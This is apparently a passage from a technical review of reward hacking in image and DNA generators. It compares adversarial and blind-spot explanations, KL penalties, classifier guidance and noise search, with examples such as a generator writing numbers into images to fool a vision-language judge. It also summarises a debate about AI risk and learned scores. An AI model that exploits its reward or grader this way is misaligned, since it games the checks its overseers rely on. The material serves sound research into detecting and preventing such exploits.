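In a further test, the prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign, and the reward came from a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), which judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. Over 20 images per condition, the average probability of a yes was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance, 0.78 with eight samples and 0.83 with damping. Ordinary guidance lowered the reward it was supposed to raise, so although Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the result as hacking, it is failed optimization, much like plain AlignProp in Kim and Sim's experiments. Choosing the best of 16 unguided images gave 0.90, and choosing the best of 16 damped ones gave 0.91.

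### Visible defects from a generator with discrete outputs

For fine-tuned generators, the main evidence of visible flaws comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained two versions of Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Janus-Pro makes images the way a language model writes text. It picks discrete tokens from a codebook of 16,384 and shrinks the image 16-fold in each direction (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Janus-Pro*). A picture of 384 by 384 pixels is therefore a sequence of 576 tokens, or about 8,000 bits.

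Hong and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on the training prompts from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which had already trained Janus-Pro on an ensemble of rewards. The generator had neither continuous outputs nor access to the reward's gradient. If reward hacking in images depended on either, this setup should have been fairly safe from it.

The study compared four reward settings. The first used HPS, which predicts human preference. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third used ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS and Grounding DINO.

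Training on each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the objects and lowered scores for human preference and aesthetics. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and with the smaller generator the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Under all four settings, Hong and colleagues found structural defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a systematic blind spot of current rewards.

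### A detector for artefacts

For their remedy, ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues asked an existing vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". An automatic procedure rewrote the question, without retraining the model, until the answers separated clean images from defective ones. It used only about 200 labelled images and the model's own mistakes.

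On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and defective images, ArtifactReward ranked the clean one higher in 161 and tied in 2, for an accuracy of 80% when a tie counts as half. ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards, reached 68%. They don't describe a separate test set, so the 80% may be somewhat too high.

The results of adding ArtifactReward to the training reward are a better check. The table shows realism scores from the WISE benchmark, which uses the language model GPT-4o to judge the images.

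| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on any reward | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| Ensemble from T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

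ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons, which is also mild evidence against a strong form of the adversarial account. ArtifactReward is an ordinary network with no special protection, and an optimizer trained Janus-Pro against it for thousands of steps. If it were easy to raise the score without visibly changing the images, the optimizer could have done that and left the defects in place. Instead, GPT-4o, a separate judge, rated the images as more realistic. However, GPT-4o may share some of ArtifactReward's weaknesses, and a generator with continuous outputs might have found an exploit that Janus-Pro could not.

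Results without ArtifactReward are better than claims of universal failure suggest. Every reward made the smaller generator's images more realistic. For the larger generator, realism fell under HPS and Grounding DINO but rose under the other three rewards. HPS is the clearest case of overoptimization. Hong and colleagues report that it raised the larger generator's aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism, agreement with the prompt and the overall benchmark score.

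Some of the artefacts may have been there from the start. The ArtifactReward score did not meaningfully increase during training on the existing rewards, which is consistent with a generator that was already producing defects and a reward that did nothing to remove them. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. This is reasonable for an object detector, which should still detect a cow if it has five legs. If extra legs don't affect the reward, training doesn't favor adding them, though they may appear as a side effect of something the reward does favor.

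A widely used aesthetic predictor gave the defective image the higher score in 118 of the 202 pairs, and the quality metric MANIQA did so in 122. Training a model to raise such a score could well create artefacts, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

### From a slight preference to a ruined image

Even small visible flaws can do harm. *Follow-Your-Preference*, a 2025 paper on filling in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, vivid colours and rich detail, while PickScore favours dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions. (Mao and colleagues, however, list oversaturation as a bias of both.) PickScore suited a generator that already made vibrant images, and HPSv2 suited one whose images were plain, so a reward that corrects one generator's style can push another's to an extreme.

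*Pref-GRPO* describes how training can magnify such a preference. GRPO, the method it criticizes, generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as would scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. So when all the images in a group are about equally good, the generator still learns just as strongly from differences in their scores, which may reflect only a preference for stronger colours.

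In line with this, HPSv2's scores varied less within each group than those of another reward, UnifiedReward, and training on HPSv2 led to hacking sooner. UnifiedReward produced a different visible fault, a drift towards unnaturally dark images. This explanation applies to fine-tuning, which the Gaussian theory does not cover, and it requires no adversarial direction. It also isn't specific to images, since developers use GRPO to train language models too.

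### Blind spot or adversarial direction

The simplest explanation for visible artefacts is that the reward model never learned to penalize them. The two images in a comparison may differ in composition, colour and subject at once, so few comparisons isolate a flaw such as a sixth finger. More data of the same kind may not solve this. The preference reward in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* was trained on images from more than 100 generators, but training with it still relied on a separate penalty for observed hacks.

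Defenders of the adversarial view can reply that the final image doesn't show how the hacking began. A generator, unlike an attacker, has no limit on how far it may change an image. In the linear example, the invisible one-level shift added 3.5 points. A shift of 30 levels in the same direction would add about 105 and visibly damage the image. If the optimizer continues as long as the score rises, an exploit that starts out invisible will become visible. The correlation that Kim and Sim found between reward sharpness and falling quality would fit this explanation.

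They can also object to the choice of generator. Janus-Pro can change a picture only by replacing tokens, each of which alters a whole patch, so its exploits are likely to be visible whatever the reward model's other weaknesses. Hong and colleagues show that visible flaws are enough for reward hacking when outputs are discrete, but their experiment can't rule out that a diffusion model, which can change pixels slightly, has an additional way to exploit the reward.

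This reply makes the adversarial account hard to refute with pictures alone, because the account now allows both visible and invisible damage. To separate the two, someone could edit an ordinary picture, without consulting the reward model, until it has the same colours, composition and defects as an oversaturated image from a hacked generator. If the copy scores as high as the original, the visible features explain the reward. If it scores much lower, the difference measures how much the optimizer gained from details that people don't notice. The same method would work for exploits that are visible but not defects, such as words written into a picture to sway a judge.

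## Whether an image generator can reach adversarial images

Someone attacking a classifier can edit an image's pixels directly, but an optimizer working through an image generator can change only the generator's weights, its starting noise or the direction of each denoising step. The generator may therefore be unable to produce a high-scoring adversarial image, even one that is nearly identical to a good image. Text has a similar obstacle. Zhang and colleagues had to replace tokens in a language model's output to give a reward model gibberish, because an ordinary language model almost never writes such strings.

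### What the decoder allows

Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoises a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, which its decoder turns into 786,432 pixel values. Small changes to the latent can therefore move an image in at most 16,384 independent directions, or 1/48 of the directions in pixel space. In the linear example, an optimizer limited to a random 1/48 of the directions would gain about half a point from a change of the same length. That is √(1/48), or about 14%, of the original 3.5 points, but still more than 100 times the effect of a random change.

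However, the decoder learned to reproduce real pictures, so it mostly changes an image in ways that real pictures vary, and a reward model has probably learned those variations best. A generator can still produce fine detail. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make images that are hard to compress, and it filled both foreground and background with intricate detail. But a generator would have to place such detail very precisely to exploit a particular network.

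### Classifier guidance at ten times the strength

This problem came up early in classifier guidance, a way of making a diffusion model produce a chosen class of image, such as "hen". Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradient during denoising. At each step, the generator proposes a Gaussian distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image, with mean μ and variance Σ. Guidance moves the mean:

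new mean = μ + s · Σ · ∇log p(y | x_t).

Here p(y | x_t) is the classifier's probability that the noisy image x_t belongs to class y, and s is the strength of the guidance. The formula comes from multiplying the generator's Gaussian by the classifier's probability and treating the log-probability as linear over one small step. Guidance of strength s weights each image by roughly p(y | x)^s, which gives the reward-tilted distribution with log p(y | x) as the reward and s = 1/β.

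Dhariwal and Nichol report raising s by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples. This seems to be good evidence that it is hard to make a generator produce them.

But unlike preference rewards, this reward has a ceiling, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. If the classifier gives an adversarial image a probability of 100% and a genuine one 99%, the tilt at s = 10 favours the adversarial image by a factor of only 0.99^−10, or about 1.1. The factor rises to 1,024 if the classifier gives the genuine image only 50%, so the incentive to produce adversarial images is large mainly where the classifier is unsure about genuine ones.

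The formula also limits the classifier's push when it would be most dangerous. Σ shrinks as denoising proceeds, so the classifier has the least influence in the last steps, when the finest details form.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, were more suspicious of classifier guidance. It follows a classifier's gradient, as adversarial attacks do, and the standard measures of image quality at the time, FID and the Inception score, both rely on an image classifier. Guidance might therefore have improved those measures by fooling that classifier.

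They tested this by removing the classifier. They trained a single diffusion model with class labels but hid the label at random, so that the model could predict the noise ε in an image z with or without the class c. During generation they exaggerated the difference between the two predictions:

ε_guided = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z).

By Bayes' rule, the difference between two perfect predictions would be proportional to the gradient of log p(c | z), so this still guides towards the class. But the predictions come from a network trained to remove noise, and their difference need not be the gradient of any actual classifier. Varying w gave a similar trade-off between FID and Inception score. Those gains therefore do not require fooling a classifier, though classifier guidance may still have fooled its classifier to some extent.

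### Noisy classifiers and robust ones

Training on noisy images should make a classifier harder to exploit, at least at high noise levels. In the linear example, random noise with a standard deviation of σ in each pixel value moves the score by about σ. If σ is 0.01, useless weights barely affect the classifier's training loss. If σ is 1, the same weights move its score by about 1 on every training image, so training should shrink them, which leaves less to exploit. This protection weakens as the noise decreases, and by the end of denoising the classifier is close to an ordinary one.

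Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, doubted that it was enough. A classifier's training loss depends on its probabilities, not its gradients. A variation in the probabilities can be too small to affect the loss and still have a steep slope. When they followed the gradient of an ordinary guidance classifier at the lowest noise level, the images gained adversarial noise.

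As an alternative, they trained the classifier on attacked images. They added Gaussian noise to each image, altered it along the gradient to fool the classifier, and then trained the classifier to give the correct label. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier got the image wrong, because a full attack on an already noisy image could overwhelm the early stages of training.

| ImageNet, 128 × 128 pixels | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
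|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. The ordinary classifier achieved 2.94 points of the total 3.06-point improvement in FID. If its gradient had pointed mostly in adversarial directions, the robust classifier would probably have made a bigger difference. However, FID depends on a network that guidance might fool.

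Human raters also preferred the images made with the robust classifier, which is better evidence that the ordinary gradient was making images look somewhat worse. Part of the improvement may just come from stronger guidance, since the robust classifier raised precision and lowered recall, as guidance does. Still, adversarial directions seem to have been a problem for classifier guidance, though a modest one.

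### Bears that a classifier calls cats

Clark and colleagues removed most of these protections in their experiment with bears, dogs and mice. They used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ordinary photographs without diffusion noise. They applied it only to finished images and used its gradient to train the generator's weights, with the log-probability of "cat" as the reward. The experiment showed that fine-tuning can steer a diffusion model towards images that a particular network misclassifies.

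The animals had cat-like textures, and Clark and colleagues concluded from this that the classifier relies heavily on texture. Editing pixels directly could have made the classifier label the bear a cat without any visible change to the bear, but the generator visibly changed its fur.

One likely reason is that the same weights have to work for every prompt and every draw of noise. A cat-like texture works on many animals, while an invisible pattern usually has to suit the particular picture. Other results from the same project fit this explanation. A generator tuned on the names of 45 animals also applied its new style to trees, spaceships and an old man. One tuned on PickScore also did fairly well on HPSv2, but both rewards are versions of CLIP, so a shared weakness could also explain that result.

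The example pictures that Clark and colleagues show have cat-like fur, but they could also contain a hidden pattern that affects the classifier's output. A simple check would be to blur or recompress the images slightly and classify them again, because this often removes fine adversarial patterns but leaves the fur.

### Searching for the right noise

Fine-tuning changes what the generator can make. *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the generator fixed and searches for noise z that maximizes the reward r(G(z)), where G is the entire process that turns noise into an image. The reward's gradient passes back through all 50 denoising steps. The sampler adds fresh noise during these steps, and the method optimizes that noise too. At 16,384 numbers per step, the optimizer can adjust about 800,000 numbers, slightly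 more than the number of pixel values in the image. However, the final image must still come from the decoder.

Optimizing for a reward can push a fixed generator away from the images it ordinarily makes. Tang and colleagues first tested this on a toy diffusion model whose outputs were points on a ring, with a reward that peaked outside it. After 1,000 gradient steps, every output had left the ring. They then asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and rewarded the average brightness of the pixels, and after 50 steps the duck was white.

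They blame noise that a Gaussian would almost never produce. In 16,384 dimensions, nearly every draw has a length close to √16,384 = 128. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but draws almost never land near it. The generator never saw such noise in training, so its errors on it can be large. *CARINOX* (2025), which optimizes noise to make images match their prompts, gives the same reason for restraining the search.

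Tang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for untypical noise. They cut z into m short pieces of k numbers each, with k = 2 by default. M₁ is the length of the average piece, which should be near zero. The chance that Gaussian noise would give so large a value is at most

p₁ = min( 1, 2 · exp(−m·M₁² / 2k) ).

A second bound, p₂, checks whether the numbers in the pieces have the right spread and are uncorrelated. The search then maximizes

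r(G(z)) + γ · average of [ log p₁ + log p₂ ],

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the average is over random reorderings of z, since Gaussian noise should look typical in any order. With 8,192 pairs, the all-zero vector passes the first check perfectly but has a p₂ of about e^−650.

In tests that rewarded whiteness when the prompt asked for a black animal and blackness when it asked for a white one, the penalty slowed the search a little and kept the animals much closer to the requested colour. Stopping the unpenalized search early didn't work as well. With three learned rewards, the noise drifted less even without the penalty, so the penalty made less difference. But it kept the HPSv2 and PickScore scores from falling when the search maximized an aesthetic predictor.

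The resulting scores were very high. The table compares the penalized search with fine-tuning. Each column shows the results of optimizing that column's reward.

| Method | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Policy gradient (Black and colleagues) | 7.18 | 0.287 | – |
| Gradient fine-tuning (AlignProp) | 8.94 | 0.330 | – |
| Noise search, 1 minute per image | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
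| Noise search, 10 minutes per image | 10.68 | 0.354 | 25.16 |

The aesthetic predictor learned to rate images from 1 to 10, so the score of 10.68 is at least 0.68 points too high, and probably much more, since few images deserve a 10. A fixed generator with typical-looking noise can therefore reach images that a learned reward badly overrates. We can't tell from the scores whether the excess came from visible features or from hidden detail.

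Tang and colleagues distinguish images that leave the generator's normal range from images that score highly while looking almost the same as ordinary ones. They attribute the second kind to undertrained reward models and set that problem aside. The penalty was not designed to prevent the second kind, although it matters most for the adversarial account.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that restraining the noise isn't enough to prevent even visible failures. They show that a tiny change to the noise can produce a markedly different image, and prove that closeness in noise does not guarantee closeness in images. When they ran the method of Tang and colleagues on the prompt "generate an image of a fly" with the aesthetic reward, it produced a high-scoring picture without a fly. With a reward for darkness, it produced almost black images that were missing the white cat in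 the prompt.

Their objection makes sense because the penalty measures only whether the noise looks random as a whole. A vast number of noise vectors meet that standard, and the optimizer can pick the one for which the reward model's error is largest. The best of a billion typical draws would also be typical noise, but choosing it would produce a KL divergence of about 20 nats from the reference model.

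Zhai and colleagues instead penalize an approximate KL divergence between the images that the optimized noise and the original noise would produce. People preferred the results in 80% of direct comparisons, even though the reward scores were lower. This again seems to correct visible drift. An image-space penalty prevents invisible exploits only if the reference model assigns the exploited image a lower probability than the original.

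A side experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that a generator's limits can help an optimizer. Some rewards have no usable gradient, so they tried estimating one by adding random noise to the finished image and measuring how the score changed. This did poorly on the aesthetic reward. Slightly varying the generator's noise and comparing the resulting images worked much faster. They explain that the aesthetic predictor can evaluate only real-looking images. An optimizer that stays within the generator's range apparently gets a more useful signal from each score.

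### Two images that look the same

*GARDO* gives a formula for how strongly the exact optimum under a KL penalty prefers one image to another:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [ p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂) ] · exp(ΔR/β),

where ΔR is the difference between their proxy rewards. If the reference model considers the two images equally likely, only the exponential remains. With ΔR = 1 and β = 0.1, that is the 22,000-fold preference calculated earlier.

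The KL penalty could rule out the small, meaningless alterations that concern Kim and Sim, but it offers no protection if the reference model can't distinguish the altered image from the original. If the reference model considers the altered image less likely by more than 10 nats, the original scores higher after the penalty. Spread over 786,432 pixel values, 10 nats is a very small amount per value.

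The linear example gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that the reference model's versions of a picture differ only in fine grain, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation of τ in each pixel value, independently of the others. The optimum then shifts the grain in the reward's favourite direction, and the average score rises by exactly

τ² / β.

If τ is 0.01, or about two and a half levels in an 8-bit file, and β is 0.1, the gain is 0.001 points. At this β, the 3.5 points gained from the one-level shift would offset a 35-nat drop in log-likelihood under the reference model, but the shift causes a drop of about 60,000 nats. A viewer sees no difference, but the reference model can add up small discrepancies over all the pixels, just as the reward model does.

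More generally, when rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve, the optimum raises the average reward by their variance divided by β. A feature that varies a lot between ordinary images can therefore raise the reward much more than one that barely varies. If differences in colour move the score by a standard deviation of 0.3, shifting towards the favoured colours gains 0.9 points at β = 0.1, 900 times the gain from the grain. This would explain why hacked images are so often oversaturated. It also suggests that a well-enforced KL penalty should block most invisible exploits but leave many visible ones open.

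There are several reasons not to rely on this too much. Real grain isn't independent from pixel to pixel, and a diffusion model may capture fine detail poorly, particularly when it works in a latent space that leaves most of that detail to the decoder. Lowering β raises the gain, and at β = 0.0001 the grain alone would add a full point. In a training run without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't penalize the 60,000 nats. Guidance can also miss the exact optimum for reasons unrelated to the reward model, as Dandapanthula and Boffi showed in the Gaussian case.

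*GARDO* instead concludes from its formula that only images with undeserved rewards need a penalty. The method applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images in each batch whose rewards look most suspicious. To find them, it counts how many other images each image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average number that image beats on two other reward models. *GARDO* reports that this was enough to prevent reward hacking in its experiments.

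This check should be good at catching an invisible pattern tailored to one reward model, because the other two scores would hardly change. It would miss one that raises all three scores. *GARDO* also replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress, but the penalty then no longer counts drift from before the replacement. In the grain example, each replacement would let the score rise by another 0.001 points.

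### The most face-like image

A debate about the risks of advanced AI depended on much the same distinction between what a generator produces and what a learned score rates highest. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component, such as boredom, could make the future terrible. Grace replied that faces are fragile in this sense too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. If AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors might be small.

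Critics objected that this was the wrong test. An AI that uses a learned score to choose between plans will look for the plan with the highest score, so they said the right comparison was the image that a face detector scores highest, which doesn't look human. They argued that learning what is typical is much easier than learning a score that stays accurate when something powerful is trying to maximize it.

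Grace's defenders answered that nobody makes faces that way. A generator samples from what it has learned, and even its most probable random input, with every number set to zero, gives an ordinary face. They said a planner could work like a guided diffusion model, with one network generating realistic plans and another steering towards good ones. More computation would make the plans more realistic without making them grotesque. The failure to worry about would be a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse in place of a happy person.

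The critics accepted that a generator can keep the results realistic, but said it does so by favouring what is typical. This works for faces, which are common in the training data, but less well for a plan better than any people have tried. They predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when guided by a face classifier.

The defenders' example with zeros holds for a GAN, the kind of generator that made Grace's faces, because a GAN turns random numbers into an image in a single pass. The example is doubtful for diffusion models, because Tang and colleagues name all-zero noise as an input that can cause large errors. Their method is between the two positions because it maximizes a learned score, but only over images that a fixed generator can make. The white duck is a realistic picture of the wrong thing, as the defenders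 would expect. Zhai and colleagues got almost black images from the same method, which are closer to what the critics feared.

The critics' claim about maximizing a detector also depends on the detector. Following an ordinary classifier's gradient mostly adds meaningless noise, but Kawar and colleagues found that following a robust classifier's gradient adds features of the target class that people can recognize.

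## Separating continuity from gradients and from image content

Comparisons between image and text rewards usually change the output type, the access to gradients and the content being judged all at once. Some experiments come closer to changing one at a time.

### Continuous images without gradients

The policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues uses the reward's scores but not its gradients, and training with it still produced an exploit. To reward pictures that matched their prompts, they had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each picture, and then scored how similar the description was to the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

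This exploit is easy to see and works on almost any picture. It depends on image content, because it works only if LLaVA treats writing in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows. A generator that uses discrete codes can also draw letters, so the exploit doesn't depend on continuity.

Black and colleagues also rewarded images for being hard to compress, and the generator eventually produced noise with no recognizable content. File size is measured exactly, so there was no learned reward to exploit. But the result shows that optimizing only for a score can push a diffusion model into very fine detail, where one would expect adversarial patterns.

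In their one measurement of how quickly quality falls, they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and no KL penalty, and checked the images with a separate aesthetic predictor. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score had begun to drop for one prompt, "four wolves in the park". They describe the drop as not severe. The oversaturation in *Pref-GRPO* was worse, and that run also trained a continuous generator, FLUX.1-dev, on scores alone.

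### The same reward with and without gradients

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same rewards with several optimizers. It plotted prompt alignment and diversity against the training reward, so the generators can be compared at equal reward rather than equal training time.

With an aesthetic predictor as the reward, the gradient methods ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but alignment and diversity fell sharply. The method of Black and colleagues, which trains on scores alone, also lost diversity quickly and never reached a comparable aesthetic score. We therefore can't tell from the plots whether score-only training would have kept better alignment at the scores where the gradient methods did badly.

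Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, follows the reward's gradient too. It maximizes the average of

γ^(t−1) · r(x̂₀) − α · KL( p(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ),

where t is the number of denoising steps left, x̂₀ is a one-step estimate of the finished image from x_{t−1}, and α sets the strength of the KL penalty. The factor γ is below 1, so the early steps, where the estimate is poor, count for less. When HPSv2 was the reward, SQDF had the best alignment and diversity at equal reward. Adding a KL penalty to the other methods mostly didn't close the gap. Setting γ to 1 raised the final aesthetic score but caused a large drop in alignment and diversity, with no change in gradient access.

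In a further experiment, the aesthetic predictor was a black box that could be queried only a limited number of times. SQDF and an earlier method, SEIKO, each trained an approximation of the reward and followed that approximation's gradient. PPO, a policy-gradient method, used the scores directly. All three methods had KL penalties.

| Method | Gradient | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
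|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-UCB | Of an approximation | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Of an approximation | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | Of an approximation | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

PPO's images matched their prompts about as badly as SEIKO's, even though PPO gained much less reward. Which of the two did worse is uncertain, because PPO's ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.30 over three runs. SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF-Bootstrap differ much more clearly, by 2.8 points of ImageReward, even though they had the same kind of gradient and nearly the same aesthetic score. Whether an optimizer has gradients is therefore rather little help in predicting how much damage it will do at a given reward.

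Some of this damage may not be adversarial. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so it does not reward the generator for keeping the requested subject.

### Images made of discrete tokens

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, studied Infinity-2B, which builds an image from discrete tokens in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. For each prompt, they generated 195 images and kept the one that a given reward scored highest. They then tested the chosen images on a separate prompt-alignment benchmark to check for what they call verifier hacking, in which the search overfits to the reward's biases.

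Choosing images by aesthetic score slightly lowered the benchmark's texture score, from 0.61 to 0.58, and its spatial score, from 0.26 to 0.23. The colour score fell by 0.01, and the other three didn't change. Choosing by ImageReward improved all six scores. On another set of prompts, choosing by CLIP score lowered the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 5.88.

These effects are mild, but the optimization is weak too. Best of 195 can move a generator at most about 4.3 nats from the reference model, so the results don't show that tokens make the reward harder to exploit. However, a stronger search did not do obviously more harm. Beam search, which keeps several partly finished images and extends the best of them, raised the aesthetic score to 7.75 with 390 images. ImageReward was 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the untuned generator.

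Discrete tokens also didn't make the reward hard to raise. Riise and colleagues compare their results with those of Nanye Ma and colleagues for FLUX.1-dev, where the best random search over 96 images raised the aesthetic score by 0.59. Random search over only 54 Infinity images raised it by 0.86. The two generators differ in size, training and probably in how varied their outputs are, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of continuity. But if discreteness were a strong defence, one would expect the score to rise less for Infinity than for FLUX.1-dev.

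Training puts more pressure on the reward than selection does. Hong and colleagues found distorted objects after training Janus-Pro, which also uses discrete tokens. *STAGE* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO training made Janus-Pro's outputs less diverse and often degraded its images.

The experiments in *IDRF* (Gromadskii, Li and colleagues, 2026) allow a comparison between learning from scores and using gradients on discrete images. They use MaskGIT, which fills in a 24 by 24 grid of tokens from a codebook of 16,384, and reward it with CLIP's similarity between the image and a prompt. One version learned from scores alone, without a penalty. The paper's method, IDRF, adds a penalty that compares how well two networks fill in hidden tokens in the generator's outputs. One network is the frozen reference, and the other is retrained on those outputs. If the retrained network is as good as possible,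 the gap between their losses is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model. A third method, ReDGE, leaves the generator unchanged and optimizes each image's tokens with 400 gradient updates.

| Method | CLIP (optimized) | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 128 steps with guidance | 23.11 | −0.73 | 21.10 | 25.05 |
| Scores only, no penalty | 26.12 | −0.49 | 20.61 | 22.57 |
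| Scores only, IDRF penalty | 27.74 | 0.88 | 22.11 | 27.72 |
| Gradients, ReDGE | 37.77 | 0.30 | 21.38 | 25.98 |

ReDGE's CLIP score is 10 points higher than IDRF's, but IDRF's images score higher with all three other judges. Much of ReDGE's gain therefore doesn't seem to come from better images. ReDGE's average CLIP score corresponds to a similarity of about 0.38, well above the 0.3 or so that Salvatore and colleagues gave for real pictures (possibly with a different version of CLIP). So an optimizer with gradients can apparently inflate an image reward considerably through discrete tokens. ReDGE's other scores are still higher than the untuned generator's, so image quality did not collapse.

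The run without a penalty is a less convincing example of hacking, because training improved every score over its starting point, the untuned generator at 4 steps, which has an ImageReward of −2.17 and a PickScore of 18.24. Gromadskii and colleagues report that the run's images became blurry, and two judges score them below the untuned generator's images, but those images were made with 128 steps, while the trained generator uses only 4.

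In all of these systems, a decoder turns the tokens into pixels before the reward model scores the image. *X-Omni* (2025) uses a fixed diffusion model as the decoder. "Discrete" therefore describes the optimizer's choices but not the reward model's input.

### Gradients through DNA and proteins

The clearest tests of gradients on discrete outputs come from biology. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model that generates 200-letter DNA sequences. The reward was a network's prediction of how strongly a sequence would switch on a gene in a human liver cell line.

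Their method, DRAKES, replaces each random draw of a letter with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. If π_k is the probability of letter k, G_k is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature, the letter gets the weight

w_k = exp( (log π_k + G_k)/τ ) / Σ_j exp( (log π_j + G_j)/τ ).

At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one letter. For the finished sequence, DRAKES gives the reward network real letters and uses the weights only to compute the gradient. Wang and colleagues found that this worked better. Any exploit is therefore also a real DNA sequence rather than an impossible blend of letters.

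To check for overoptimization, they trained a second activity network on a different half of the chromosomes. Another network predicted whether the cell's machinery could access the DNA, which should be true of active sequences. Gromadskii and colleagues later re-evaluated these models alongside their own, which they trained on the same reward.

| Training | Gradients | Held-out activity | Predicted accessible | Correlation with natural three-letter patterns |
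|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.18 | 2.0% | −0.04 |
| DRAKES | Yes | 5.61 | 92.3% | 0.89 |
| DRAKES, no penalty | Yes | 6.41 | 82.8% | 0.31 |
| Policy gradient, no penalty | No | 7.43 | 0.1% | 0.24 |
| IDRF | No | 7.22 | 95.3% | 0.68 |

Removing the KL penalty from DRAKES raised the activity score from a second, held-out network but lowered accessibility and made the sequences much less like natural ones. Wang and colleagues explain that sequences on different chromosomes are often very similar, so splitting the data by chromosome didn't make the two activity networks independent.

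The score-only run without a penalty did far more damage. Its sequences contained only 5 thymines, one of the four letters of DNA, among 384,000 letters. Both unpenalized runs generated sequences in 128 steps and, judging by their stated batch sizes, scored about 128,000 sequences during training. The score-only run reached a higher reward, so stronger optimization may explain part of the difference. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) had instead predicted that gradient methods would perform better because they get a signal for each letter.

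A rough comparison at similar reward also counts against the idea that gradients are the main danger. Gromadskii and colleagues quote another group's result for diffu-GRPO, a score-only method, which reached an activity of 5.86 with 33% of sequences accessible. DRAKES with its penalty reached 5.61 with 92% accessible.

The two unpenalized runs exploited the same reward in different ways. Sequences from DRAKES without a penalty had a median log-likelihood of −281 under the reference model, close to the −277 that would result from assigning equal probability to all four letters at every position. Repetitive DNA is easy to predict, so the score-only sequences had a median of −163, the highest of any method Gromadskii and colleagues measured, and a filter for improbable outputs would not have removed them.

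The same score-only training on text had a similar result. When the reward was a classifier's probability of a one-star rating, 906 of 1,000 generated product reviews never ended, and many repeated words like "junk". The classifier assigned these reviews a higher one-star probability than it assigned real one-star reviews.

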